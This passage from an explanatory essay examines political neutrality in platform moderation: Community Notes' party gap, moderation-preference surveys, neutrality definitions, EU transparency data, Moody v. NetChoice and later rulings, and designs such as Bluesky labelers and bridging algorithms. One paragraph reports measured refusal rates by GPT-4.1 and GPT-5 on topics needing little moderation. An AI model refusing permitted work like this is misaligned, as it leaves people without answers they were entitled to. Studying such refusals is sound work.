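Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. The ratio falls to 1.7 or 2.1 when the researchers use only one of their two ways of inferring party, so its exact size is uncertain, but Republicans' posts received more helpful notes either way. The gap was widest for health, where Republicans wrote 82% of the posts with helpful notes, and narrowest for the economy, where they wrote 64%.

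Anyone can propose a note out of spite, but a note needs support from both camps to be rated helpful. Of the 1,011 notes users proposed on Joe Biden's posts, only 13 earned that rating. The party gap was larger among helpful notes than among proposed ones, which is the opposite of what we should see if Democratic volunteers were simply ganging up on Republicans. The gap also can't be explained by Republicans posting more, because Democrats had written more of the posts in a random sample of 474,394 in English, even after Musk bought the site.

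A better objection is that Republicans' posts may have reached more people who might write or rate a note. Renault and colleagues counted posts, not views, and other research found that X's ranking gave right-leaning accounts extra exposure. When Renault's team compared how often proposed notes succeeded, they controlled for follower numbers, verification and topic, and the odds were still 63% higher for notes on Republicans' posts. But follower numbers are an imperfect measure of views, so exposure may explain part of the 2.3 ratio.

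These results are awkward for Musk and Zuckerberg, who both justified moving from professional fact-checkers to notes by saying the fact-checkers were biased against the right. On X, a method that gives neither side control over the verdict still corrects Republicans more often than Democrats. The finding covers American politics over 18 months, and it could change if the parties' habits do.

### Disagreement about the rule itself

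Even when a platform applies a rule evenly, people can disagree about how strict the rule should be. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed a hateful post to 13,475 people in ten countries. The post called for the punishment of "filthy animals" and was modelled on an example from Twitter's guidelines. The researchers randomly varied whether it attacked someone over ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation, then asked what a platform should do about it.

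Overall, 72% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend its author, and 7% wanted it to do nothing. Responses varied little by the target of the post and more by country. In the United States, 56% wanted removal or suspension, compared with 82% in France. In eight of the ten countries, people on the right were less likely than people on the left to want removal or suspension. The gap ranged from 14 percentage points in France to 24 in the United Kingdom. In Slovakia and South Africa, ideology made no clear difference.

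Before they saw the post, participants placed themselves on a scale from protecting free speech to preventing harm. In every country, those near the harm-prevention end were more likely to want removal or suspension, by 11 points in Slovakia and by 30 in Sweden and the United States. The two questions are nearly the same, which makes this result less surprising. Still, it suggests that people disagree about R and M, the harms from a wrongful removal and a missed violation, and not only about whose side deserves protection. American research that Theocharis and colleagues cite is mixed on whether people disagree about whom to protect. One study found that Democrats and Republicans largely agree about which groups to protect and differ over how much to remove, while another found that Americans were more tolerant of hateful speech from their own side.

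In most of these countries, a platform cannot choose a politically neutral level of strictness. Even if the software treats every mirrored pair alike, a lenient threshold is closer to what the right wants and a strict one is closer to what the left wants. But a majority wanted firm action against this post even in the United States, the most reluctant country. Most people on both sides may therefore accept the justification for narrow rules against dehumanising threats. The post was extreme and came without any context, however, and borderline posts would presumably divide people much more.

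### Whether full neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that full political neutrality in AI is impossible. Their case has several steps:

- There is no neutral point on the political spectrum, because a moderate view is also a political position.
- Neutrality itself affirms values, such as tolerance and civility, that some people reject.
- Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
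- Nobody can fully verify neutrality, since consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden.
- AI models learn from biased data and biased people, and their answers vary, so a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular case.

They think owners can still approximate neutrality, and they propose eight ways to do it. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". For single answers, a model can refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable views or label its bias. A whole system can treat everyone alike, mirror each user's politics or publish its leanings. Across the market, many systems with different biases can balance one another. They designed these methods for chatbots, but most have counterparts in moderation. A platform that declines to judge political claims is refusing, and one that publishes its prompt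 is being transparent. Gab, X and Bluesky together might offer some neutrality through diversity, at least to people who use all three.

The argument that inaction favours the strong is about outcomes, but a referee who applies the same rules to both teams isn't biased just because the better team wins. Hidden intentions make it hard to judge an owner's motives, but the mirrored test doesn't depend on motives. The argument about values is harder to answer, because a rule against threats does rest on the belief that people should be able to argue without fear. Fisher and colleagues concede, though, that neutrality of justification may be possible for those who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance. A platform would then have to justify its rules with reasons that don't assume one way of life is best. A ban on spam could meet that standard, but Frank's ban on blasphemy couldn't,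 since Lindell's reason for it was his faith.

The strongest reply comes from Jonathan Stray, a Berkeley researcher, who defines neutrality as something people can measure. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that a chatbot should give the answer with "maximum equal approval". Researchers ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their view, not whether they agree with it. They discard any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

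A platform could compare draft rules by the share of people on the left and on the right who accept each one. Suppose 64% of the left and 60% of the right accept a rule against threats and dehumanising language, while 20% of each accept a ban on all political posts. Support for the ban is perfectly balanced, but the platform would choose the narrower rule because more people on both sides accept it.

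Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested the idea on chatbot answers about 20 American controversies, with 7,434 participants. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means neither approval nor disapproval. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph averaged 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals. Answers that took a person's side scored only slightly higher with that person, at about 0.75. Abortion was the hardest case for conservatives, whose approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one on their side.

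This is good evidence that people who disagree can approve of the same text, but it is weaker evidence about moderation. A chatbot can give each side a paragraph, while a post has to stay up or come down, and even a warning label will usually please one side more. Someone must also decide which sides count, as Stray acknowledges. If a platform asks open racists whether they accept its rule on racism, it may find no rule that everyone can live with. If it leaves them out, it has already made a political judgment, though one that most people would defend.

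Fisher and colleagues are right if full neutrality means passing all five tests at once, because the invented example shows that even two can conflict. But a platform can treat mirrored insults alike, or find a rule that most people in each camp accept, and an auditor can check whether it has done so. The US government has required "ideologically neutral" AI from its contractors since July 2025, as Stray and colleagues note, but that requirement means little until someone chooses a test for neutrality.

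### What outsiders can measure now

Anyone can examine a published rule or survey people about its justification. Outsiders can also estimate sanction rates if suspensions are visible, as Mosleh's group did on Twitter, and run mirrored posts through publicly available models. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes repeated tests of this kind on material the researchers thought needed little or no moderation. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 1.2%, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.4% of responses. GPT-5 refused most often on abortion, while the moderation tool most often flagged topics sensitive in China. Refusals also changed over time, but the researchers lacked the evidence to link this to political pressure. Such tests cover the model as its maker sells it, and a platform's own prompt and thresholds may change the results.

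Community Notes are still the best public record because X releases the notes and ratings, but the system has changed since the party-gap study. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that AI accounts wrote 7.4% of notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and that users rated 18.0% of these helpful, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. The ratio of 2.3 may no longer hold, but researchers could recalculate it.

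The largest official record comes from the European Union, whose main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, requires companies to send a statement of reasons to a public database for each moderation action that affects a user. Companies must also publish summary reports, which have followed a common template since the second half of 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the database with the reports for the eight largest social networks in that half-year, using 630 million statements. The table's two columns, which should match, show how many times some of these platforms acted on their own initiative against breaches of their own terms.

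| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

X sends the database statements only about illegal content, so the database omits X's enforcement of its own rules, where Musk's values would be most likely to enter. In nearly all the statements it does send, X describes the content as synthetic media and says it used no automation, although it had usually acted on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call that implausible. They gave X the lowest possible score for its database records but one of the highest for its summary report,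 so a good summary report is weak evidence of good records. They suspect that separate teams produce the two.

The reports also include precision and recall for automated moderation. X claims a recall of 98.7%, Facebook 52% and YouTube 0.15% for users' content. YouTube still reports 98.9% accuracy because most posts are harmless. Each company does its own measuring, so these figures are not reliable evidence that X's software catches almost twice as many violations as Facebook's. X gave figures for only 7 of the EU's 24 official languages.

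Even complete records would not settle a dispute about political bias, because researchers can't connect a statement in the database to a particular post or user. This protects privacy, but it prevents them from sorting removals by the author's politics or checking whether a removed post broke the rule. The eight networks also don't include Gab, Gettr, Parler or Truth Social. The same law is supposed to give researchers access to data inside the largest platforms, which could supply the missing posts, but Trujillo and colleagues report substantial barriers to this access. For now, equal error rates are the hardest kind of neutrality for an outsider to test, so outsiders have to take an owner's claim of equal error rates on trust.

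## Finding out who can overrule the owner

Outside researchers have to take many of an owner's claims on trust, but some other parties can demand records or force a change. Identifying these parties first can help avoid blaming an owner for a rule that one of them imposed.

| Party | How it can change the owner's target | Main limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| App stores, hosts and payment firms | Set conditions and drop platforms that refuse | Some platforms can survive without them |
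| Advertisers | Stop buying advertisements | An owner may accept the loss |
| Legislatures | Require or forbid kinds of moderation | Constitutional rights, above all in the United States |
| Courts | Block a law or a regulator's order | They act only when somebody sues |
| Regulators | Demand records, investigate and fine | The laws that give them their powers |
| Governments as customers | Refuse to buy | Companies can do without the contracts |

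### Suppliers and advertisers

Suppliers can act fastest. Apple gave Parler a day to produce a plan, and Apple's demands later changed what iPhone users saw. The First Amendment didn't prevent this, because it restricts governments, not companies. But suppliers' power is limited. Gab lost its place in Google's store and still didn't ban hate speech.

Advertisers' only power over a platform's rules is to stop paying, and an owner who can afford the loss may tell them to stay away, as Musk did in November 2023. American regulators have since made it harder for advertisers to act together. In June 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic on the main condition that Omnicom not join agreements to steer clients' money away from publishers because of their politics. Individual advertisers can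 still avoid any site, but an owner such as Musk now has less to fear from an organised boycott, so a regulator can strengthen an owner's position as well as weaken it.

### *Moody v. NetChoice* and the feed as speech

The most important American decision on whether legislatures can overrule an owner is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It concerned laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021, when politicians in both states accused the large networks of silencing conservatives.

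Florida's law covers platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users. It bars them from demoting posts by or about political candidates, and from acting against a news organisation because of what it publishes. They must also apply their rules "in a consistent manner". Texas's law covers social networks with more than 50 million monthly users and bars them from removing, demoting or demonetising posts because of the viewpoint expressed. Both laws require platforms to give users reasons for removals. Gab, Gettr, Parler and Truth Social are far too small for either law to apply.

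Texas's lawyer told the justices that, for example, his state's law would let a platform delete every post about al-Qaeda but not only the posts that praised it. A platform would therefore have to either host praise for terrorists or ban discussion of them. In effect, the law required platforms to pass one test of neutrality, equal treatment of mirrored posts.

Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), sued to block both laws. One federal appeals court largely sided with them and another with Texas. In July 2024 all nine Supreme Court justices agreed to set aside both appeals rulings because neither court had worked out everything the laws covered. The associations had challenged the laws as a whole, so the courts had to compare the laws' unconstitutional uses with their constitutional ones. For example, nobody had established whether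 the laws applied to direct messages or to Uber.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also explained how the First Amendment applies to the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. She relied on older cases, which held that a newspaper speaks when it chooses which opinion pieces to print, and that the organisers of a parade speak when they choose who may march. The state can't force either to include a message it would rather leave out. A shopping centre that had to admit people handing out leaflets lost its case because it wasn't expressing anything itself. Kagan thought a feed is more like the parade. The platform writes standards about what it disfavours and builds software to apply them, and the result is its own expression, even though strangers wrote the posts.

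Texas replied that the platforms accept nearly everything, so they can't be expressing much. Kagan answered that the parade organisers had also been lenient and could still exclude the one message they disliked. By that reasoning, Gab has as good a claim to protection as Facebook, although it removes far less. Texas also said it wanted to restore balance. Kagan held that a state can't override private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance", even when a few companies control much of the public's attention.

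This part of the opinion was guidance for the lower courts and didn't finally strike down either law. Justices Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch agreed only with sending the cases back. Thomas thought the majority should not have discussed the feeds on such an incomplete record.

### What the Supreme Court left open

The majority said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online". X's For You feed probably doesn't fit that description, because people chose its weights and X filters it under its own rules.

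Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a person has made an expressive choice when an owner tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model decides what that means. With a policy prompt this vague, the model's maker would share in the decision. An owner who wrote a detailed policy and tested it on examples could more convincingly call the tool's decisions his own.

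Barrett also asked whether a platform keeps its protection if people abroad make the decisions, since foreigners outside the United States have no First Amendment rights. That could matter for UpScrolled or Mastodon.

Civil liberties groups disagree about how much *Moody* protects. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024), written for the privacy group EPIC, argues that *Moody* clearly covers only curation that enforces a platform's own guidelines. The digital rights group EFF reads the ruling more broadly and thinks that choosing which users' posts to recommend is inherently expressive. The difference matters most for ranking. On McBrien's reading, an owner who demotes insults under a published rule would be protected, but one who promotes whatever gets replies might not be.

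### American rulings since 2024

Florida's case returned to Judge Robert Hinkle, who had first blocked the law in 2021. In his *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, June 18, 2026), he rejected the state's argument that algorithms choose the posts without human involvement. He reasoned that the First Amendment covers "mixed curation" by people and machines because people write the standards and build the software that applies them. But he said a platform that mainly shows users whatever keeps them engaged might have to accept regulation that would be unconstitutional elsewhere.

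Hinkle also thought two of Florida's rules were probably too vague to enforce. The ban on giving candidates' posts a more or less prominent position is impossible to obey, because every post in a feed is above or below another. Florida replied that the rule requires chronological order, but that isn't in the text. The consistency requirement could expose a company to severe penalties whenever a jury thought two decisions didn't match.

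He remarked in passing that a decision made by a program written in advance would be hard to call inconsistent. He was pointing out a contradiction in Florida's case, but the remark is doubtful as a general claim because language models can classify matched posts differently.

Neither side won outright. *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Hinkle set a non-jury trial for September. NetChoice lists the case as in progress and says the Supreme Court left in place the orders blocking the laws. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026) blames the Supreme Court's demanding standard for the need to hold a trial over such a law. The Texas case has also been back in the lower courts since 2024.

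States have had more success with laws about children. Florida bans social media accounts for children under 14 and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. On October 14, 2026, a federal appeals court allowed the state to enforce this law (White, 2026, *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law*). The three judges thought the law was probably content-neutral because it applies only to platforms that combine algorithms with certain features, such as ones that encourage heavy use. MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026) quotes them as saying that Truth Social "is just as likely as Instagram to be affected".

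Texas did worse with a law that requires platforms to monitor and filter material harmful to minors. *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred* (Calvert, 2026) reports that an appeals court blocked the law in late July. In September the trade associations were asking the court to stand by its decision, according to MediaPost's *Court Should Reject Texas Push To Revive 'Harmful' Content Law* (2026). Different courts decided the Florida and Texas cases, and neither decision is final, but together they suggest that an American state can restrict how a platform is built more easily than it can tell the owner which posts to hide.

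Missouri tried another approach in May 2025, when its attorney general, Andrew Bailey, announced a rule that would make platforms let users choose outside moderators. In Techdirt's *moody v. netchoice* archive, Mike Masnick argues that the rule ignores the Supreme Court's decision. The rule differs from the Texas law because the state would not favour any viewpoint. But it would still make a platform deliver feeds that its owner had not chosen, which was the companies' main objection in *Moody*.

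### The federal government's own target

On July 23, 2025, Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order requiring language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, neutral models are "nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

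The order's wording is not neutral. It lists critical race theory, systemic racism and "transgenderism" among the ideas it objects to, but names no comparable ideas from the right. Its ban is also hard to enforce because it depends on the developer's intention. xAI says nobody ordered Grok 4 to search for Musk's opinions, so it could argue that the ban doesn't cover those searches. The exception for visible judgments is more useful because it rewards companies for publishing their prompts. A partisan chatbot could qualify if its developer disclosed its instructions and it also met the truthfulness requirement.

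In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask each vendor for documents such as usage policies and a summary of how it built and tested its model. Vendors must also give users a way to report bad answers. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The guidance relies mainly on disclosure and sets no minimum score for neutrality.

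This doesn't apply to how X or Facebook moderates posts. It can affect xAI because xAI sells Grok to the government, but a company could sell agencies one version and give the public another.

In February 2025 the FTC asked the public for evidence of "censorship" by technology companies, including bans, demotion and loss of income, and took comments until May. It also asked whether platforms had broken their own terms or acted together in ways that harmed competition. The first question is a legitimate one for a consumer regulator, because a platform that breaks a promise to its users may be deceiving them. But the request alone did not force any platform to change a rule, and by using the word "censorship" the FTC suggested which answer it expected.

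The State Department has put pressure on content moderators. In May 2025 it announced visa restrictions for foreigners it considers responsible for censoring Americans. That December, according to Reuters, it told consular staff to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in content moderation or fact-checking. It also barred five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on platforms. Researchers have challenged the policy in court. The policy doesn't change a platform's rules, but it may make it harder for an owner to hire people to apply them. It could hurt moderators who remove child abuse images or fraud as well as those who judge political posts.

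### What European regulators can demand

The EU's Digital Services Act gives regulators more power over an owner than any American law does. Platforms must tell users why they restricted a post. Users can appeal, and can then take the dispute to an independent body, although the platform doesn't have to accept its decision. The largest platforms, including X and Facebook, must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. These risks include illegal content, harm to elections and harm to freedom of expression, so removing too much can count against a platform. These platforms must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user.

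The critics' best argument is that somebody has to decide what counts as harm to public debate, and a company facing a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover may remove lawful posts to be safe. The Act's defenders can reply that it doesn't list opinions for platforms to delete. National regulators and the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, said in a November 2025 report that the risk of such harm comes from a platform's design and large-scale effects, not from individual posts. That answers the charge that officials order removals, but companies still have an incentive to remove too much.

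The first fine under the Act is often misdescribed. On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches set out by Pingen (2026), in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*:

- X sold blue checkmarks without properly checking who the buyers were, so the mark misled users about whether an account was authentic.
- Its public archive of advertisements left out information such as who had paid, and was hard to search.
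- It failed to give researchers effective access to public data.

The Commission did not fine X for its hate speech rules, the political leaning of its feed or refusing to delete anything. The stated breaches don't support the claim that the fine punished Musk's opinions, so anyone who makes that claim has to argue that the Commission targeted X because of those opinions. In February 2026, X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

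A separate case deals more directly with the platform's content. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes an investigation, opened on January 26, 2026, into whether X had assessed the risks of Grok before adding its functions to the platform. The main concern was manipulated sexual images, some of which might amount to child abuse material. The Commission also extended an investigation of X's ranking that had begun in December 2023. Opening a case doesn't prove a breach, but investigators can demand internal documents, which could show things that X's published code can't, such as what its staff knew about the feed's effects.

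Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January 2026, also after reports about sexual images made with Grok. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that on October 14 Ofcom said X had met agreed targets for reviewing reports of suspected illegal content faster, but that it still had serious concerns about how X handled illegal hate and terrorist material. The investigation then entered the phase in which Ofcom decides whether X broke the law. X had meanwhile changed its systems to block pornography for users who hadn't verified their age.

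Ofcom therefore changed X's practice without issuing a fine. But the targets measure the speed of reviews, not their accuracy. To judge whether users are better off, Ofcom would also need to know how many lawful posts the faster reviews removed.

### Whether the owner should have the final say

A legal right to choose a platform's rules doesn't settle whether an owner should have that much power. Defenders of owners usually cite editorial freedom, users' right to leave and the danger of state control.

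Editorial freedom is a good defence of a site like Frank. People who disliked its announced ban on blasphemy could ignore the site, much as they could ignore a religious magazine. The comparison works less well for X, because everyone who buys a newspaper sees the same front page and can criticise the editor for it, but each user of X sees a different feed and can't tell what is missing.

Users can leave a platform, as the growth of Bluesky and UpScrolled shows. But someone who leaves X usually loses the audience they built there, which a journalist or a small business may depend on. An owner can also make leaving harder, as Musk briefly did by banning links to rival networks.

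The danger of state control has the most evidence. The politicians behind the Texas and Florida laws said openly that they wanted to help conservatives. The 2025 order on AI lists ideas the administration dislikes, and Meta may have rewritten its rules out of fear of Trump. A government that can correct an owner's bias can also impose its own, and a later government of the other party would inherit the same powers.

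Critics of owners point first to scale. Facebook and YouTube each have more than two billion users, so one person's change of mind can alter the rules for a large share of humanity. The Supreme Court's legal conclusion didn't depend on size, but size matters morally if a feed can influence what people believe, and the field experiment on X's 2023 algorithm suggests that it can, at least modestly. This objection is weak against Gab or Frank, which few people use.

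Concealed rules are a more serious problem for owners because such rules weaken two of the arguments in owners' favour. The majority in *Moody* relied on standards that Facebook and YouTube had published. An owner who secretly demotes a kind of post may have the same legal right, but can hardly claim to offer the public an openly edited product. Users also can't decide to leave over a rule they don't know about.

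On these facts, an owner's claim to the final say is strong on a small platform with published rules and much weaker on a large one that hides them. That weakness is a reason to make the owner disclose the rules and how the platform applies them, because disclosure helps users of any politics and still lets the owner choose the target. It doesn't justify letting a government choose which opinions the platform carries.

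Even that remedy has legal limits in the United States. A 2022 California law required large platforms to publish their terms and to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. X sued, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court held that requiring these reports probably violated the First Amendment, because it forced the company to take positions on controversial subjects. In 2025 California agreed not to require them. X still has to file its terms with the state, but it doesn't have to reveal how often it applied its rules on those subjects.

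## Choosing a design that serves people who disagree

An owner who publishes every rule still applies the same rules to people who want different things. Four designs try to avoid this. People can join different platforms, choose their own filters on one platform, rely on corrections that opposing camps both accept, or use a model that predicts how different people would judge a post. All four give some of the owner's power to someone else, though someone still has to choose.

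### Many platforms with different rules

The simplest answer is to let people leave. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a society of many communities, each with its own rules, which anyone could join or quit. People then don't have to agree on how the harm of a wrongful removal (R) compares with that of a missed violation (M). Gab can choose one ratio of R to M and Mastodon another, and users can join the platform they prefer. An owner who fears losing users also has a reason to fix rules they hate.

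People do seem to sort themselves across platforms, though more by politics than by views on moderation. *Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem* (2024) compared 117 million posts about the 2020 American election on nine networks. Gab, Parler and similar sites had more uniform politics and more unreliable content than the mainstream networks. The paper calls such sites "echo platforms" because the whole network acts as an echo chamber, which researchers had previously looked for in groups within a single network.

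*Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) added the 2024 election, Bluesky and Truth Social, and classified the news sites that people linked to. Between 2020 and 2024, the share of Twitter's links that went to left and centre-left sites fell from 64% to 44%. Bluesky's users leaned strongly left, and Truth Social's were far to the right. Taken together, Bluesky's and X's 2024 users resembled Twitter's users in 2020.

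Few people seem to have changed their minds. Of the 6,786 people in the study who were active on Twitter in both years, 96% of those on the left and 87% of those on the right stayed on the same side. This suggests that Twitter's politics changed mainly because different people were using it. But the researchers collected the two years' data in different ways, relied on one organisation's ratings of news sites, and don't claim to know what caused the sorting.

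Leaving a platform often means giving up friends and customers, and users can't choose a platform's rules separately from the people on it. Someone who likes Bluesky's rules on nudity but wants to argue with conservatives has to give up one or the other. A defender of exit could still call it a success when people who disagree use different platforms, since nobody thinks religious freedom has failed because Baptists and Catholics attend different churches, though people who leave a church can usually keep their friends and customers.

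Leaving can also make things worse for those who stay. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that when the most dissatisfied customers leave, a firm loses the people most likely to complain and make it improve. If X's left-leaning users were most likely to object to a new rule, their departure made such rules easier to keep. Corrections may also become scarcer where people need them most. On Truth Social, 80% of the classified links went to sites the rating organisation considered questionable, compared with 3% on Bluesky.

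Being able to leave a platform protects people least when they are harmed by a platform they don't use. If someone posts a woman's home address on one network, having chosen a different network doesn't protect her. In practice, legislatures and app stores therefore have to set minimum rules that apply to every platform. Somebody also has to decide how easy leaving should be, for example by requiring platforms to let users take their contacts with them.

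### Filters that users choose

The case for choice within one network is older than Bluesky. *Protocols, Not Platforms* (2019), by Mike Masnick of Techdirt, proposed that social networks work more like email. Email uses a protocol, or shared technical standard, so a Gmail user can write to an Outlook user even if they have different spam filters. Masnick, who later joined Bluesky's board, thought competing filters would give people a choice of rules without cutting them off from each other.

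In a related 2020 proposal, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues suggested that independent companies, which they called "middleware", filter and rank posts on the large platforms. A church, a newspaper or a civil rights group could each offer a filter. The legal scholar Daphne Keller replied that it was unclear who would pay for this, that many small firms would have to repeat the same expensive work in many languages, and that a filter would need to read posts by a user's friends who had never agreed to it. Bluesky avoids most of the privacy problem because its posts are public, but the other two objections still apply.

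Bluesky comes closest to putting these ideas into practice. It moderates in layers:

1. The company removes some posts and accounts. Users of its app can't bring them back.
2. The company's own labelling service marks other posts with labels such as "porn", "rude" or "intolerant". Each label has a default effect, which is to hide the post, put a warning over it or simply display the label. Users can change many of these settings.
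3. Outside labelling services add labels of their own, which affect only the people who subscribe to them.

Suppose the company labels an insulting post "rude" and shows a warning by default. Ana keeps the default and sees the warning, Ben has switched the warning off and sees the post, and Carla subscribes to a stricter service that hides it. Parler's click-through notices gave readers a similar choice, but readers couldn't choose who did the labelling. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) explains that anyone on Bluesky can offer a moderation service or subscribe to one.

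The company opened the system to outsiders in March 2024, and *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) counted 62 accounts offering labels by May 1. Blacksky, a community built around Black users, offers its own labels on the same protocol. *Building a Culture of (Digital) Safety* (Lauwerends, 2026) introduces these labels with an account of "digital blackface", in which people who aren't Black pose online as Black. A service that knows its community can look for harms like this, which a general label such as "intolerant" doesn't single out.

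Most users probably depend on the company's defaults. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company's labels apply automatically, while people have to find and subscribe to any others. The paper covers 10.7 million labels that the company put on posts in 2025, of which 7.3 million were for "porn". The typical porn label arrived in seven seconds, which suggests that software applied it. The typical "rude" label took more than eight days, arriving after most readers would have seen the post.

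To check accuracy, Singh and colleagues judged 1,000 labelled posts and 1,000 random ones. They agreed with 84% of the company's labels but estimated that it caught only 22% of harmful posts. The second figure is less certain because the random sample probably contained few posts that the company had labelled, and because the researchers may define harm more broadly than Bluesky does. Still, anyone who relies on the default gets much less filtering than the list of labels suggests.

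Users also can't opt out of the first layer. Those who wanted Jesse Singal banned could already block him, but a personal filter can't remove someone for everyone. In October 2025 users objected to a ban Bluesky had imposed. Sheffield (2025), in *User ban controversy reveals Bluesky's decentralized aspiration isn't reality*, argued that the protocol was so complicated that even the largest alternative network built on it hadn't yet become independent. According to Bluesky's *Community Guidelines*, other apps on the protocol set their own terms. That does little for a banned user if those apps still rely on Bluesky's servers.

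Governments add to this minimum. Bluesky runs separate labelling services for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil, and users connecting from those countries can't adjust them. Singh and colleagues found that these services had applied only 115 labels, all from the German, Turkish and Brazilian services, so their effect had been very small.

Until recently, people often didn't know that Bluesky had labelled their posts. *Introducing the moderation inbox* (Rodericks, 2026) says that adult-content labels usually came with no message, and that the company couldn't contact people whose accounts were on independent servers. On October 30, 2026, Bluesky began testing an inbox in its app that shows users what the company has done to their posts and lets them appeal. The inbox also lists strikes against an account, but *Bluesky app gains a moderation inbox that shows strikes against accounts*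 (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company doesn't say how many strikes lead to a permanent ban. So users can choose how strictly to treat rudeness, but they can't tell how close they are to the most serious penalty.

### Notes that both sides find helpful

Bridging means acting only on judgments shared by people who usually disagree. Community Notes is the largest example. Volunteers rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and software then fits this formula, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published when they worked at Twitter:

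predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software chooses all the numbers together so that its predictions come close to the real ratings, using no information about the raters' politics. People who rate the same notes alike get similar viewpoint numbers, and people who tend to disagree get numbers with opposite signs. When a rater's and a note's viewpoint numbers have the same sign, the last term raises the predicted rating.

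X shows a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40. The software makes this threshold hard to reach with support from only one side by penalizing helpfulness more heavily than viewpoint. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of the note's helpfulness score, but only 0.03 times the square of its viewpoint score. If viewpoint can explain why people liked a note, the software therefore attributes most of their support to viewpoint.

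Suppose ten people rate each of three notes. To keep the arithmetic simple, we set the overall mean to 0.5, every rater's leniency to 0, and the raters' viewpoints to −1 for the left and +1 for the right.

| Ratings | Share of ratings that are "helpful" | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 left and 5 right, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.00 | 0.49 | Yes |
| 5 right "helpful", 5 left "not helpful" | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | No |
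| 10 right, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.42 | 0.08 | No |

Raters with different viewpoints agree on the first note, so only helpfulness can explain their ratings. Raters split by viewpoint on the second note, so viewpoint explains all of its ratings. The third note would win a vote unanimously, but nobody on the left has rated it, so either viewpoint or helpfulness could explain its popularity. The model attributes that popularity to viewpoint because it penalizes viewpoint less than helpfulness. A few favourable ratings from the left would raise the note's score considerably.

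The real system now combines several models and extra checks, but they use the same basic idea. In Wojcik and colleagues' survey, people who saw a misleading post with a note selected by the formula were about 26% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw it alone. Democrats found the formula's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by a simple supermajority vote and other baselines, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful.

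#### Accuracy, speed and the share of notes shown

The notes that appear are usually good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) comes from X's own team, but it cites outside research. One study found that 97% of the notes it examined on Covid vaccines were entirely accurate, and another found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. There are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines, so notes on other subjects may be less accurate.

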